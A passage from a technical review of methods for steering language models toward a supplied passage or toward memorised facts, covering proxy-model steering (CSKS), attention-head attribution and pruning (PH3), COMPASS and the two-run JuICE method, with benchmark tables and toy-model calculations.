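To test less artificial conflicts, Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-72B on DynamicQA, with α from −2 to 2. The share of answers that agreed with the passage rose steadily with α. CSKS beat the instruction, CAD and COIECD on all three kinds of fact (stable, changing and disputed), with an especially large lead on disputed facts. But reliable sources disagree on disputed facts, so a model that adopts its passage's claim isn't necessarily giving a better answer. Mentioning the disagreement would often be more useful, but it earns no credit on the test.

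Wang and colleagues also tried smaller proxies for Qwen2.5-72B. A pair of 0.5B models had only a slight effect, but the 3B pair occasionally did better than the 7B pair. The effect of the 1.5B pair is less clear, because the paper describes it as very significant in one place and marginal in another. They suggest that small proxies suffice because they only have to convey how far to follow the context, while the target supplies the knowledge. Going by parameter counts, two 3B proxies add about 8% to the target's computation per token, compared with 19% for two 7B proxies.

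GPT-3.5-Turbo responded strongly, even though CSKS could adjust only five tokens at each step.

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama proxies | 51.2 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| PopQA, Qwen proxies | 56.6 | 75.1 | 84.7 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 94.7 |

With the Llama proxies at α = 1, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher than Llama-3-70B, the model the proxies were made for. Wang and colleagues used each pair of proxies on only one dataset, so we can't tell from the table which pair steers better. They reported no results for GPT-3.5-Turbo at negative values of α and no tests of its other abilities.

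### The cost to knowledge and reasoning

Wang and colleagues measured side effects on two benchmarks. MMLU is a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, from which they took two subjects in each of four areas. 2WikiMultiHopQA consists of questions that require linking several facts. The table gives the percentage correct on MMLU and the exact-match score on 2WikiMultiHopQA for Qwen2.5-72B.

| α | MMLU | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
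|---|---|---|
| −2 | 85.0 | 48.0 |
| −1 | 85.5 | 53.5 |
| −0.5 | 86.5 | 54.5 |
| 0 (unsteered) | 86.5 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 85.7 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 85.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.5 | 84.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 83.1 | 46.6 |
| Small Qwen model alone | 76.8 (7B) | 26.4 (3B) |

At α = 1, the setting in the main comparison, steering lowered scores modestly, by 1.2 points on MMLU and 1.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. At α = 2, the losses grew to 3.4 and 7.9 points. On MMLU, the humanities subjects lost the most, falling from 79.0% to 74.9%, while the science and engineering subjects lost less than two points. Even at the extremes, the steered model scored well above the small models.

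For Qwen, there is little reason to raise α above 1 on the main test. At α = 1 it already scores 89 on MuSiQue and 92 on PopQA, so a higher α could add at most 11 and 8 points. Raising α also nearly triples the loss on MMLU and quadruples the loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The smallest differences may be partly chance. Judging from the percentages, the MMLU sample had about 1,400 questions, and the loss at α = 1 amounts to 17 of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* accompanying the CSKS paper that they reported no error bars, citing limited computing resources. The steady decline in accuracy as α moves away from zero is better evidence of a real loss than any single figure.

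MMLU questions normally come without a passage. If the two proxies differed only in how they treat a passage, they would agree on these questions and α would change nothing. The decline in the MMLU score means that they also differ in some other way. One possible source is their training data, in which the positive proxy always learned to give a wrong option and the negative proxy always learned to give the right one. If this training still has some effect without a passage, a positive α would push the target towards wrong options. This might explain why α = 2 lowers the MMLU score more than α = −2 does, but not why a negative α lowers it at all.

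An operator can avoid this loss by setting α to 0 whenever a request has no passage. Damage to requests that do have one, such as questions that require reasoning over several documents, matters more. 2WikiMultiHopQA may be closer to that case, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether the model saw the supporting documents. If it did, steering towards the context made the model worse at using it.

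No test in the paper includes an irrelevant passage, so the effect of CSKS on robustness to irrelevant context is unknown. The main test also includes no questions where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, which is when an operator would most want a positive α.

### What two options can show about free text

Two-option questions can be scored exactly, and differences in answer length or wording can't affect the result, as they do in many of the results for CAD. Results on these questions are good evidence that the difference between the proxies carries a signal about context and memory, and that this signal can override a much larger model's choice of answer.

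Results from two-option tests are weaker evidence about ordinary replies. Such a test depends on the choice of a single label, but in a paragraph the proxies alter the prediction at every token, and one odd choice becomes part of the text that all three models read next. A steered model might name Lyon in the first sentence and Paris in the third, or slip into the style of the proxies' training explanations. A two-option test would detect neither problem, and it doesn't allow an answer that gives both versions or points out that the passage looks wrong.

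Recognising a listed answer is also easier than recalling it. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on facts that had changed over time, such as the limits of cloud services, without giving them passages to read. The models got 53–76% right when they could choose from a list and 12–51% when they had to produce the answer. In 32–45% of cases, a model gave an outdated answer to the open question but picked the current one from the list. Steering towards memory in free text depends on recall, so the two-option results probably overstate how well it works. Steering towards the context should be less affected, because the model can copy the answer from the passage.

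*AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods that control language models, argues that realistic tests of steering need long-form generation and comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. The CSKS experiments include a comparison with prompting but no long-form generation. When Lou and colleagues reran CSKS with free-text answers on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it raised the share of answers that followed the context by 5 to 13 percentage points. The gains on Qwen2.5-72B were far larger, but the two sets of experiments used different models and datasets as well as different answer formats.

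### No rule for choosing α

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the best α may vary in real use, and leave automatic ways of setting it to future research. In their results at α = 1, the MuSiQue score was 66.7 for Llama, 80.8 for Gemma and 89.3 for Qwen, so an operator would have to recalibrate α for every new target model or pair of proxies.

The Sensitivity Score doesn't help in choosing α, because it always rewards following the passage, so a higher α nearly always looks better. An operator could instead cap the loss on a benchmark such as MMLU. With Qwen, a cap of one point would allow the measured values between −1 and 0.7. This keeps the model's general abilities mostly intact, but the right value within that range still depends on how often the passages are correct. To find it, the operator would need to test the model on a sample of real questions with passages from the actual source,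 including some false and some irrelevant ones, and check whether the answers are true.

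## Switching off attention heads that carry context or memory

The methods so far adjust a model's logits after it computes them. Someone with access to the model's internals can intervene before that by weakening either the context heads, which promote the answer in the passage, or the memory heads, which promote the memorised answer.

### A single memory head

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for attention heads that carry context or memory in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. Each prompt states a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital. Pairing every country with every wrong capital gave about 63,000 prompts.

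Their method, called head attribution, relies on the residual stream being a sum. Because each head adds its own vector to the stream, one can convert that vector into logits separately from everything else:

$$A_h=o_h\cdot u_{\text{Warsaw}}-o_h\cdot u_{\text{London}}$$

Here $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds at the last position, and each $u$ is the unembedding vector used to score that city. Heads with a positive value are memory heads, and those with a negative value are context heads. The calculation covers only a head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

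Yu and colleagues scaled the most promising of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads up and down on 200 examples and chose head 7 in layer 15 as the memory head. They multiplied its output by a steering strength α, where 1 leaves the output unchanged and 0 switches the head off. The best setting for favouring the context was −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution. Over all the prompts, this raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%.

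Part of this gain came from a change in how the model phrased its answers. Before the intervention, almost a third of outputs contained neither city, often because the model just repeated the country's name. The share of outputs that opened with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 13% to 91% after the intervention, and a model that has started to repeat the prompt's sentence is likely to finish it the same way.

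Steering towards memory was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of answers from memory to only about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads alone may not be enough, because MLPs help store facts.

The head was also specific to geography. When Yu and colleagues decoded the directions in which it writes most strongly, they found words such as "Italian", "Guatemala" and "Nebraska". On CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the same scaling reduced both context and memory answers and produced more invalid ones.

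### How PH3 scores and removes heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for groups of heads that would work for more than one kind of fact. They first traced the source of each answer by stopping the last position in the prompt from attending to particular words. In GPT-2 XL's middle and late layers, hiding the false capital made the memorised answer more likely, and hiding the country's name in the false statement made that answer less likely. So in the running example, the last position picks up "Lyon" directly from the context and extracts "Paris" from the representation of "France". They found that different heads in the later layers do these two jobs, and proposed that the two groups are mutually exclusive during a conflict.

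Their steering method, PH3, removes heads that work against the desired source. It finds them by path patching, a technique that measures what one head contributes while holding the other heads fixed. To score a head for its support of the context, PH3 does the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, "The capital of France is Lyon", followed by the question. Record the output of every head.
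2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which a meaningless placeholder replaces "Lyon", and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more. Hold every head at its output from step 1, except the one under test, which gets its output from step 2.
4. Measure how much this changes the lead of the context answer over the memory answer.

Averaged over many prompts, the score is

$$S_c=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(P(a_c)-P(a_m)\big)-\big(\tilde P(a_c)-\tilde P(a_m)\big)\right]$$

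where $a_c$ is the context answer, $a_m$ the memory answer, $P$ their probabilities in the original run and $\tilde P$ their probabilities in the patched run. A score for memory, $S_m$, swaps the two answers and uses a different corrupted prompt, in which the placeholder replaces "France" in both the statement and the question.

The probabilities below are invented.

| | Lyon | Paris | Lyon's lead | Context score |
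|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | |
| Head A patched | 30% | 58% | −0.28 | 0.38 |
| Head B patched | 65% | 26% | 0.39 | −0.29 |

Without the information about Lyon, head A no longer supports the answer "Lyon", so A is a context head. Head B was suppressing that answer, so switching off B should make the model rely more on the context.

PH3 ranks all heads by their score for the source the operator wants the model to rely on, then sets the outputs of the lowest-ranked heads to zero. To favour the context, it switches off the heads with the most negative $S_c$, which should be memory heads. To favour memory, it switches off those with the most negative $S_m$, which should be context heads. The operator can switch the heads back on for the next request.

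PH3's only setting is the share of heads to remove, so it has no continuous steering strength. Jin and colleagues chose this share from six values between 1% and 15% using 200 development examples. The best value was usually 5%, which is 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL.

### What PH3 achieved on older models

Jin and colleagues tested eight models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B. They scored the heads only on questions about capital cities, then removed the same heads for other kinds of question. The table gives the average share of answers that came from memory when PH3 steered towards memory, and from context when it steered towards context. The unsteered share is listed first.

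| Question | Memory answers, % | Context answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 49.7 → 93.7 | 50.3 → 88.8 |
| Official language | 27.2 → 71.2 | 72.7 → 86.7 |
| Country a city is in | 37.5 → 54.7 | 62.5 → 87.6 |
| Continent a country is on | 28.4 → 54.9 | 71.5 → 79.5 |

Steering towards memory worked well for questions about capitals and official languages. The gains for countries and continents were around half as large, although these are also geography questions. For capitals, instructing the models to answer from memory reduced memory answers to 20.8%, but these models mostly had no training in following instructions.

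PH3 was only slightly better than a prompt at steering the model towards context. On questions about capitals, a plain instruction to use the context produced 85.3% context answers, 3.5 points below PH3. Combining the two raised this to 98.4%.

The averages also hide some failures. On the continent questions, steering Meta's small OPT-1.3B model towards the context cut its share of context answers from 80.8% to 44.1%. Its memory answers also fell, to 1.6%, so more than half of its outputs gave neither answer. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false statements about capitals as short documents, PH3 raised GPT-2 XL's share of context answers from 52.8% to 91.3% but lowered Pythia-12B's slightly, from 35.4% to 33.3%.

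A more realistic test used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. PH3 raised the share of outputs containing the right answer by an average of 4.8 points across three models. The 6.2-point gain that Jin and colleagues report is for PH3 combined with an instruction, according to their detailed results, and the instruction alone added 2.4 points. Removing 3% of the heads worked better than removing 5% for all three models, so the extra heads were probably doing something useful. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they remove may have other functions and that they did not measure how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

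In another of their experiments, the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, and GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying it from the prompt. Removing context heads to protect the model's memory might therefore also stop the model from using a passage that agrees with its memory.

### Heads that change sides

PH3 assumes that a head has the same role whatever the prompt looks like. Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2b by disabling attention blocks, MLPs and whole layers, and measuring how the probability of the true capital changed with no conflict, with a substitution conflict and with a coherent conflict. Disabling the attention block made the true capital more likely in all three cases in only six of the 26 layers. Disabling the MLP did so in one layer, and disabling the whole layer did so in none.

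This test is stricter than it needs to be, because the three cases would disagree somewhat even if every part of the model had a fixed role. Without a conflict, the model gives the true answer a probability near one, so almost any damage to the model lowers it. With a coherent conflict, that probability starts near zero and can hardly fall.

Li and colleagues' results for individual heads are harder to explain away. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer under substitution, then removed the same heads under coherent conflict. Each entry below is the change in probability after removing the head.

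| Layer, head | Context answer: substitution | Context answer: coherent | Memory answer: substitution | Memory answer: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing either of the last two heads has opposite effects in the two kinds of conflict. For example, removing head 3 in layer 9 helps the context answer when the prompt has one false sentence, but hurts it when the prompt has a whole false paragraph. The memory answer changes in the opposite direction each time, so general damage to the model can't fully explain the reversal. An operator who chose this head by testing short statements and then removed it for long documents would steer the model in the wrong direction.

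Li and colleagues call these four "context heads". The name is confusing because, if removing a head helps the context answer, the head was reducing support for that answer. In Yu and Jin's terms, all four act as memory heads under substitution, and the last two act as context heads under coherent conflict.

Li and colleagues call this the "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory". The term comes from earlier research on neural networks, which found single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Here it means that one head can contribute to the use of both context and memory, and that which one it favours depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

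Specialised heads may also be rarer in newer models. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied the same conflict between recalling a fact and copying a false one from the prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated that study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They again found specialised heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but much less specialisation in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), pruning quite different sets of heads cut the word-for-word reproduction of memorised text by 44–94%. This suggests that memory for text is widely spread, but it is only indirect evidence about memory for facts.

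Prompt wording is another reason for caution, because Yu and Jin both chose their heads using a single question format. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models the false statement about a capital, followed by differently worded questions. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital in Yu and colleagues' question-and-answer format, but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of context answers from 29% to 93%, though it lowered the share in many newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't test head removal, but if such small changes can reverse a model's preference, head scores from one format may not hold for another.

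### Why removing more heads can undo the gain

If heads had separate and fixed roles, removing several harmful ones should help at least as much as removing one. Li and colleagues tested this under coherent conflict. On a small sample, they removed heads one at a time and found some whose removal made the memorised capital more likely. They ranked these heads by the size of the gain, then removed the top ones together on the remaining examples.

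| Heads removed | Probability of the memorised answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

Switching off ten heads instead of three lost almost half of the gain. Even in the best result, the memorised answer had a probability of about one in four.

A likely reason is that later layers change their output when a head is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found, in experiments on factual recall, that when one attention layer was disabled, another compensated for the loss. It also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token. If removing a head reduces that token's score, these layers may lower it less, which would cancel part of the intervention.

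Li and colleagues used a very small transformer to show how a head's role can change when an earlier head disappears. The model has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. It has learned two tasks, recalling the fact that belongs to a subject and copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In the prompt "The capital of France is Lyon. The capital of France is", the two tasks give different answers:

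- The first head marks each word with the word before it, so "Lyon" carries a mark showing that it came after "is".
- The second head, working at the final "is", looks for a word with that mark and copies it. It also looks for a known subject, finds "France" and produces Paris.

The second head is therefore a context head and a memory head at once. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the logits of the two answers are approximately

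$$z_{\text{Lyon}}=\frac{C_3e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2}\qquad z_{\text{Paris}}=\frac{C_4e^{C_2}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the second head attends to "Lyon" and "France", and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. The model outputs "Lyon" when $C_3e^{C_1}$ is the larger numerator. Without the first head, "Lyon" is unmarked and gets no special attention, so $e^{C_1}$ becomes 1 in both formulas. Most of the attention "Lyon" had received then shifts to "France".

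With invented values of $C_1=3$, $C_2=2$, $C_3=C_4=10$ and $T=10$, the logits are as follows.

| | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads active | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| First head removed | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Both heads removed | 0 | 0 |

If either head is removed alone, Lyon no longer leads, so testing heads one at a time would label both as context heads. But once the first is removed, the second is the only source of the right answer, so a method that removes both leaves the model with no source for it.

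Li and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can produce such a double-purpose head, though under strong simplifying assumptions, including a first layer that already works perfectly. The proof makes the explanation plausible for real models but doesn't show that this happened in Gemma. It also suggests a remedy, which is to run the model twice and steer with head outputs saved from the first run, before any removal has changed them.

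### COMPASS: adjusting heads while the model writes

PH3 removes the same heads for every token, whether or not the model is going wrong. Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, instead adjust heads during generation in response to signs of trouble. Their method leaves all heads active and makes some of them attend more to the passage. At each token, it works like this:

1. For every head, measure the share of attention that the current position gives to the passage.
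2. Feed the recent history of these shares to a small classifier, which estimates the risk that the model is writing something the passage doesn't support.
3. Pass the risk to a feedback controller of the kind used in thermostats. It sets a strength ρ according to how far the risk is above a target and how long it has stayed there.
4. In each layer of the upper half of the model, choose 16 heads, using their current attention to the passage and their importance to the classifier.
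5. For the next token, raise the attention scores that these heads give to words in the passage.

For head $h$ and each passage position $i$, the last step is

$$\tilde z_{h,i}=z_{h,i}+\rho\,a_h$$

where $z_{h,i}$ is the score before softmax and $a_h$ is the head's share of the adjustment. A positive ρ favours the context, and ρ is never negative, so COMPASS can't steer towards memory.

By default, the method increases attention to the passage only slightly. The default maximum for ρ is 1, and the shares $a_h$ add up to 1 across the 16 heads in a layer, so the average increase in a score is at most 1/16. With that increase, a head that gave 20% of its attention to the passage would give it about 21%. The algorithm favours heads that already attend to the context more than others in the same layer, even though Sahay and colleagues describe the method as finding heads that underuse the context.

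Given one example with an unsupported claim and one without, the classifier assigns the first a higher risk 79–95% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 samples.

COMPASS lowered the rate of unsupported answers by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points compared with the unmodified model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest reduction was on news summaries and the largest on HaluEval, a collection of question-answering and summarisation tasks. On RAGTruth, which tests whether the supplied text supports the answers, the reductions were 3.1 points for Qwen, 4.2 for Llama-2-7B, 4.9 for Mistral-7B and 5.8 for Llama-2-13B. The number of unsupported phrases per 100 tokens fell by 11–22%.

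These results are hard to judge because Sahay and colleagues don't give the original error rates. A five-point drop would halve the errors if the rate started at 10%, but would remove only a tenth of them if it started at 50%. They also list several comparison methods, including contrastive decoding and the same adjustment applied to random heads, but report no results for them. Without the random-head results, we can't tell whether the choice of heads matters or whether a small push towards the passage would work equally well on any heads.

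None of these tests targets knowledge conflicts, and COMPASS has no protection against a false passage because its classifier learned to treat departures from the passage as errors. If the passage said that the capital of France is Lyon, a model about to answer Paris could trigger the controller, which would then direct more attention to the false sentence.

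## Running the model twice to steer through its attention heads

Removing one attention head changes the input of every later head, so a head that pushed the model toward its context may begin to push it toward its memory. Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to work around this problem. In the first run, JuICE saves the outputs of a few chosen heads without steering the model. In the second, it steers the model by adding scaled copies of those saved outputs to the same heads.

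### Choosing heads from four examples

JuICE looks for heads that help in every kind of conflict, or at least never hurt. To steer towards memory, Li and colleagues used four facts about capital cities. Each fact comes in three versions: without a conflict, with a substitution conflict and with a coherent conflict. The selection has five steps:

1. Run the model on each prompt and record the probability of the first token of the true answer.
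2. Strengthen one head by several different factors and record how much the probability changes each time. Add up the changes separately for each version of the prompts.
3. Do the same with factors that weaken the head or reverse its output, and then repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the other heads.
4. Make one list of heads to strengthen and another of heads to weaken. Drop a head from a list if its total is negative for any of the three versions.
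5. Add up each remaining head's totals and keep the $K$ highest on each list.

For head $i$ and version $j$, the total is

$$S_j(i)=\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\Big[P\big(y\mid x,\ h_i\to(1+a)h_i\big)-P(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where $x$ runs over the prompts, $y$ is the target token and $h_i$ is the head's output. The factor $a$ is positive for strengthening and negative for weakening, and $a=-1$ switches the head off. $K$ is 5 for models of up to about 3 billion parameters and 10 for those of 7 or 8 billion.

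Step 4 guards against heads that favor context in some kinds of conflict and memory in others. For example, head 3 in layer 9 of Gemma-2b would probably fail the test for weakening, because removing it helps the model rely on memory only under coherent conflict.

To steer towards the context, the operator repeats the selection with the context's answer as the target. Li and colleagues took the examples for this selection from MemoTrap's proverb endings. These don't come in the three versions used for capitals, so step 4 presumably offers less protection in this direction.

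### Saving the outputs and running again

JuICE has two strengths, β⁺ for the heads on the first list and β⁻ for those on the second. β⁺ is zero or positive and β⁻ is zero or negative. Neither sign stands for context or memory, because the direction depends on which answer was the target during selection. To answer a question, JuICE does the following:

1. Run the model on the whole prompt and save the output $h_i$ of every selected head.
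2. Run it again on the same prompt. Each selected head computes a new output $h_i'$ from whatever now reaches it.
3. Before passing that output on, add the scaled copy:

$$h_i'\ \to\ h_i'+\beta\,h_i$$

4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the next token.

Li and colleagues also built a one-run version, JuNE ("Just Run Once"), to measure what the extra run contributes. It selects heads the same way but scales each head's current output, so that $h_i'$ becomes $h_i'+\beta h_i'$. At β = −1, JuNE sets the head's output to zero, as PH3 does, whereas JuICE does so only if the head's output is the same in both runs.

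An invented example shows the difference. The prompt claims that the capital of France is Lyon, and the operator wants the model to answer Paris. Both methods cancel an earlier head and a later head at β = −1. The table gives the later head's contribution to the logits for Lyon and Paris.

| | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 6 | 2 |
| Second run, after cancelling the earlier head | 0 | 5 |
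| JuNE or PH3: set the later head to zero | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE: subtract the saved output | −6 | 3 |

In the first run, the later head pushes the model towards Lyon, so a test on the intact model selects it for removal. But once the earlier head is removed, the later head pushes the model towards Paris, and zeroing it removes that effect. JuICE instead subtracts the later head's first-run output from its second-run output. The difference favours Paris by 9 logits.

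If JuICE adjusts heads in only one layer, nothing before those heads changes, so $h_i'$ equals $h_i$ and the two methods give the same first token. Any advantage of the second run therefore comes from interactions between heads in different layers.

JuICE can also overcorrect. In the example, the later head no longer adds anything to Lyon in the second run, but JuICE still subtracts 6, creating a push against Lyon that the head wouldn't produce by itself. This is useful when Lyon is the answer to avoid, but it may also put the residual stream in a state that later layers rarely processed in training.

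### Answers longer than one token

The published algorithm runs the model twice on a prompt and returns the output for one prediction, with no loop to generate further tokens. Li and colleagues also select heads using only the first token of the answer. Many answers in the experiments, such as translated proverbs, are longer than one token, but the paper doesn't explain how JuICE produces the rest.

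The most natural extension is to add each new token to the prompt and repeat both runs, so that the saved outputs always come from the same point in the text as the outputs they adjust. The first run is still unsteered, but its input now includes the start of the steered answer. If that answer starts with "Paris", the first run may already have stopped favouring Lyon, and JuICE would then be correcting a conflict that no longer exists.

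It takes less compute to run the prompt once, save the heads' outputs at its last position and reuse them for every token of the answer. But an output saved when the model was about to name a city may be a poor approximation of the same head's output three words later. This matters little if the answer is a single word, such as the name of a capital, but could matter a lot if it is a paragraph.

### What the two-layer model proves

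In Li and colleagues' two-layer model, the second head can either copy "Lyon" from the prompt (induction) or recall Paris from "France". Copying depends on the mark that the first head leaves on "Lyon". The model outputs Lyon if $e^{C_1}C_3$, the strength of copying, is greater than $e^{C_2}C_4$, the strength of recall.

Proposition 5.5 in the paper compares one run with two when induction dominates, meaning that $e^{C_1}C_3$ is much greater than $e^{C_2}C_4$. Both heads then look like context heads, so both methods cancel both of them at β = −1. In JuICE's second run, the first head disappears completely, because nothing comes before it. The second head loses the mark on "Lyon" but can still recall Paris. Subtracting its saved output leaves

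$$z_{\text{Lyon}}=C_3\left(\frac{1}{D_2}-\frac{e^{C_1}}{D_1}\right)\qquad z_{\text{Paris}}=C_4e^{C_2}\left(\frac{1}{D_2}-\frac{1}{D_1}\right)$$

where $D_1=e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2$ and $D_2=e^{C_2}+T-1$ are the attention totals in the two runs, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. Whenever $C_1$ is positive, $D_1$ is larger than $D_2$, which makes the Paris logit positive and the Lyon logit negative.

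With the earlier invented values of $C_1=3$, $C_2=2$, $C_3=C_4=10$ and $T=10$, the results are as follows.

| | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| One run, both heads removed | 0 | 0 |
| One run, only the first head removed | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| JuICE, both heads cancelled | −5.1 | 2.4 |

The one-run method leaves the model guessing at random, while JuICE recovers Paris. But the proposition compares the methods only for a fixed choice of both heads. A one-run method that removed just the first head would also answer Paris. PH3 tunes the number of heads it removes, so it could find that solution on this toy model. The theory shows how removing too many heads can backfire, but not that a single run must fail.

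The result also depends on the model being simple. It has no MLPs, its token vectors are random with so many dimensions that they hardly overlap, and its first head copies the previous word almost perfectly. To show that training can produce the double-purpose second head, Li and colleagues also assume that token vectors don't overlap at all, that attention uses no softmax and that each training example appears exactly once. In a real model, removing one head also changes what dozens of other heads and the MLPs do, and the direction of those changes isn't guaranteed.

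### Steering towards memory

The experiments used six base models: Gemma-2b, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-7B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Stability AI's StableLM 2, the smallest at 1.6 billion parameters. The test set, ParaConflict, has 200 to 500 items for each of its six kinds of fact. The next table gives the average percentage of true answers, first with substitution conflicts and then with coherent ones. PH3 used 200 examples to select its heads, while JuNE and JuICE used four.

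| Model | Unsteered | Instruction | PH3 | JuNE | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 11.3 / 0.2 | 29.6 / 10.5 | 41.1 / 42.4 | 59.4 / 52.7 | 75.3 / 73.4 |
| Llama 2 | 25.9 / 0.2 | 55.0 / 19.8 | 82.0 / 54.5 | 74.4 / 71.1 | 82.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama 3 | 11.0 / 0.4 | 70.1 / 3.7 | 78.1 / 39.2 | 77.4 / 73.7 | 84.2 / 84.7 |
| OLMo | 29.0 / 1.8 | 18.8 / 25.4 | 78.4 / 62.3 | 73.0 / 63.4 | 77.5 / 66.5 |
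| Phi-2 | 31.8 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.5 | 34.3 / 0.0 | 44.7 / 43.7 | 53.4 / 50.2 |
| StableLM | 14.1 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 43.2 | 67.8 / 51.6 | 71.8 / 63.5 |

JuICE did best on coherent conflicts for every model. On Gemma, it raised the share of true answers from 0.2% to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% Gemma gets without conflict. The methods differed less on substitution conflicts. PH3 nearly tied with JuICE on Llama 2 and was slightly ahead on OLMo, so PH3, the simpler method, may be enough for short false statements.

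PH3 may also be at a disadvantage here. Jin and colleagues usually removed 5% of a model's heads, but Li and colleagues describe their options for PH3 as numbers of heads, from 1 to 15. If that description is literal, they removed at most 1.5% of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads.

JuICE's clearest advantage over PH3 is that its heads also work for facts unrelated to the ones used to choose them. Both methods chose their heads using only capital cities. The table shows how well those heads worked for each kind of fact under coherent conflict in Gemma.

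| Kind of fact | No conflict, unsteered | Conflict, unsteered | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 94.1 | 1.1 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Official languages | 96.9 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 85.2 |
| Athletes' sports | 93.4 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 91.9 |
| Book authors | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| Company headquarters | 64.2 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 59.3 |
| Company founders | 47.0 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 43.2 |

PH3 works almost as well as JuICE on the two geographical topics but falls far behind on the others. JuICE comes within 12 points of the conflict-free score on every topic, so the heads it found in Gemma seem to affect the choice between copying and recalling in general, not only in geography.

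Such transfer doesn't always happen. With Phi-2 under coherent conflict, JuICE restored 94.1% of the capitals but only 2.1% of the company headquarters, compared with 36.2% of the headquarters when there was no conflict.

JuICE also mostly preserved accuracy on prompts without a conflict. It raised Gemma's average from 78.1% to 79.1%, whereas PH3 reduced it to 61.2%. An operator steering towards memory could therefore leave JuICE on for simple factual questions without a passage.

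Prompt wording is a more likely explanation for the gains on these prompts than better factuality, the explanation Li and colleagues give. Nearly all of Llama 3's gain, from 78.7% to 84.5%, comes from prompts about book authors, where its score rose from 55.6% to 86.5%. When Li and colleagues reworded the prompts with openings such as "According to the textbook", unsteered Llama 3 got 82.3% of the authors right. Most of the authors were evidently already in its memory, but it often continued the original sentence in some other way. StableLM's improvement on the same topic, from 6.3% to 56.2%, probably has a similar cause.

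### How much the second run adds

Most of the improvement in steering towards memory comes from choosing and scaling the heads, which takes only one run. Under coherent conflict, JuNE, which uses one run, achieved between 72% and 95% of JuICE's total gain, depending on the model. JuICE's extra run added 20.7 points on Gemma, 11 to 12 on both Llama models and StableLM, 6.5 on Phi-2 and 3.1 on OLMo.

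Li and colleagues tuned the strengths of both methods over the same range, so a stronger setting alone doesn't explain these gains. They also repeated the earlier experiment in which removing ten heads from Gemma worked less well than removing three. With one run, the result rose and fell as they removed more heads, but this instability largely disappeared with two runs, which fits the idea that changes earlier in the model had altered what the later heads were doing.

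The second run helps more when steering towards the context. On Gemma, JuNE's single run gained 7.4 points across five tasks, while JuICE's two runs gained 21.2. The gap is largest for unusual proverb endings, the task whose examples were used to choose the heads. Gemma followed the instruction in 26.5% of cases without steering, 26.8% with JuNE and 74.6% with JuICE. Steering the heads together in a single run had almost no effect on this task, even though each head had helped when tested alone.

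### Steering towards the context

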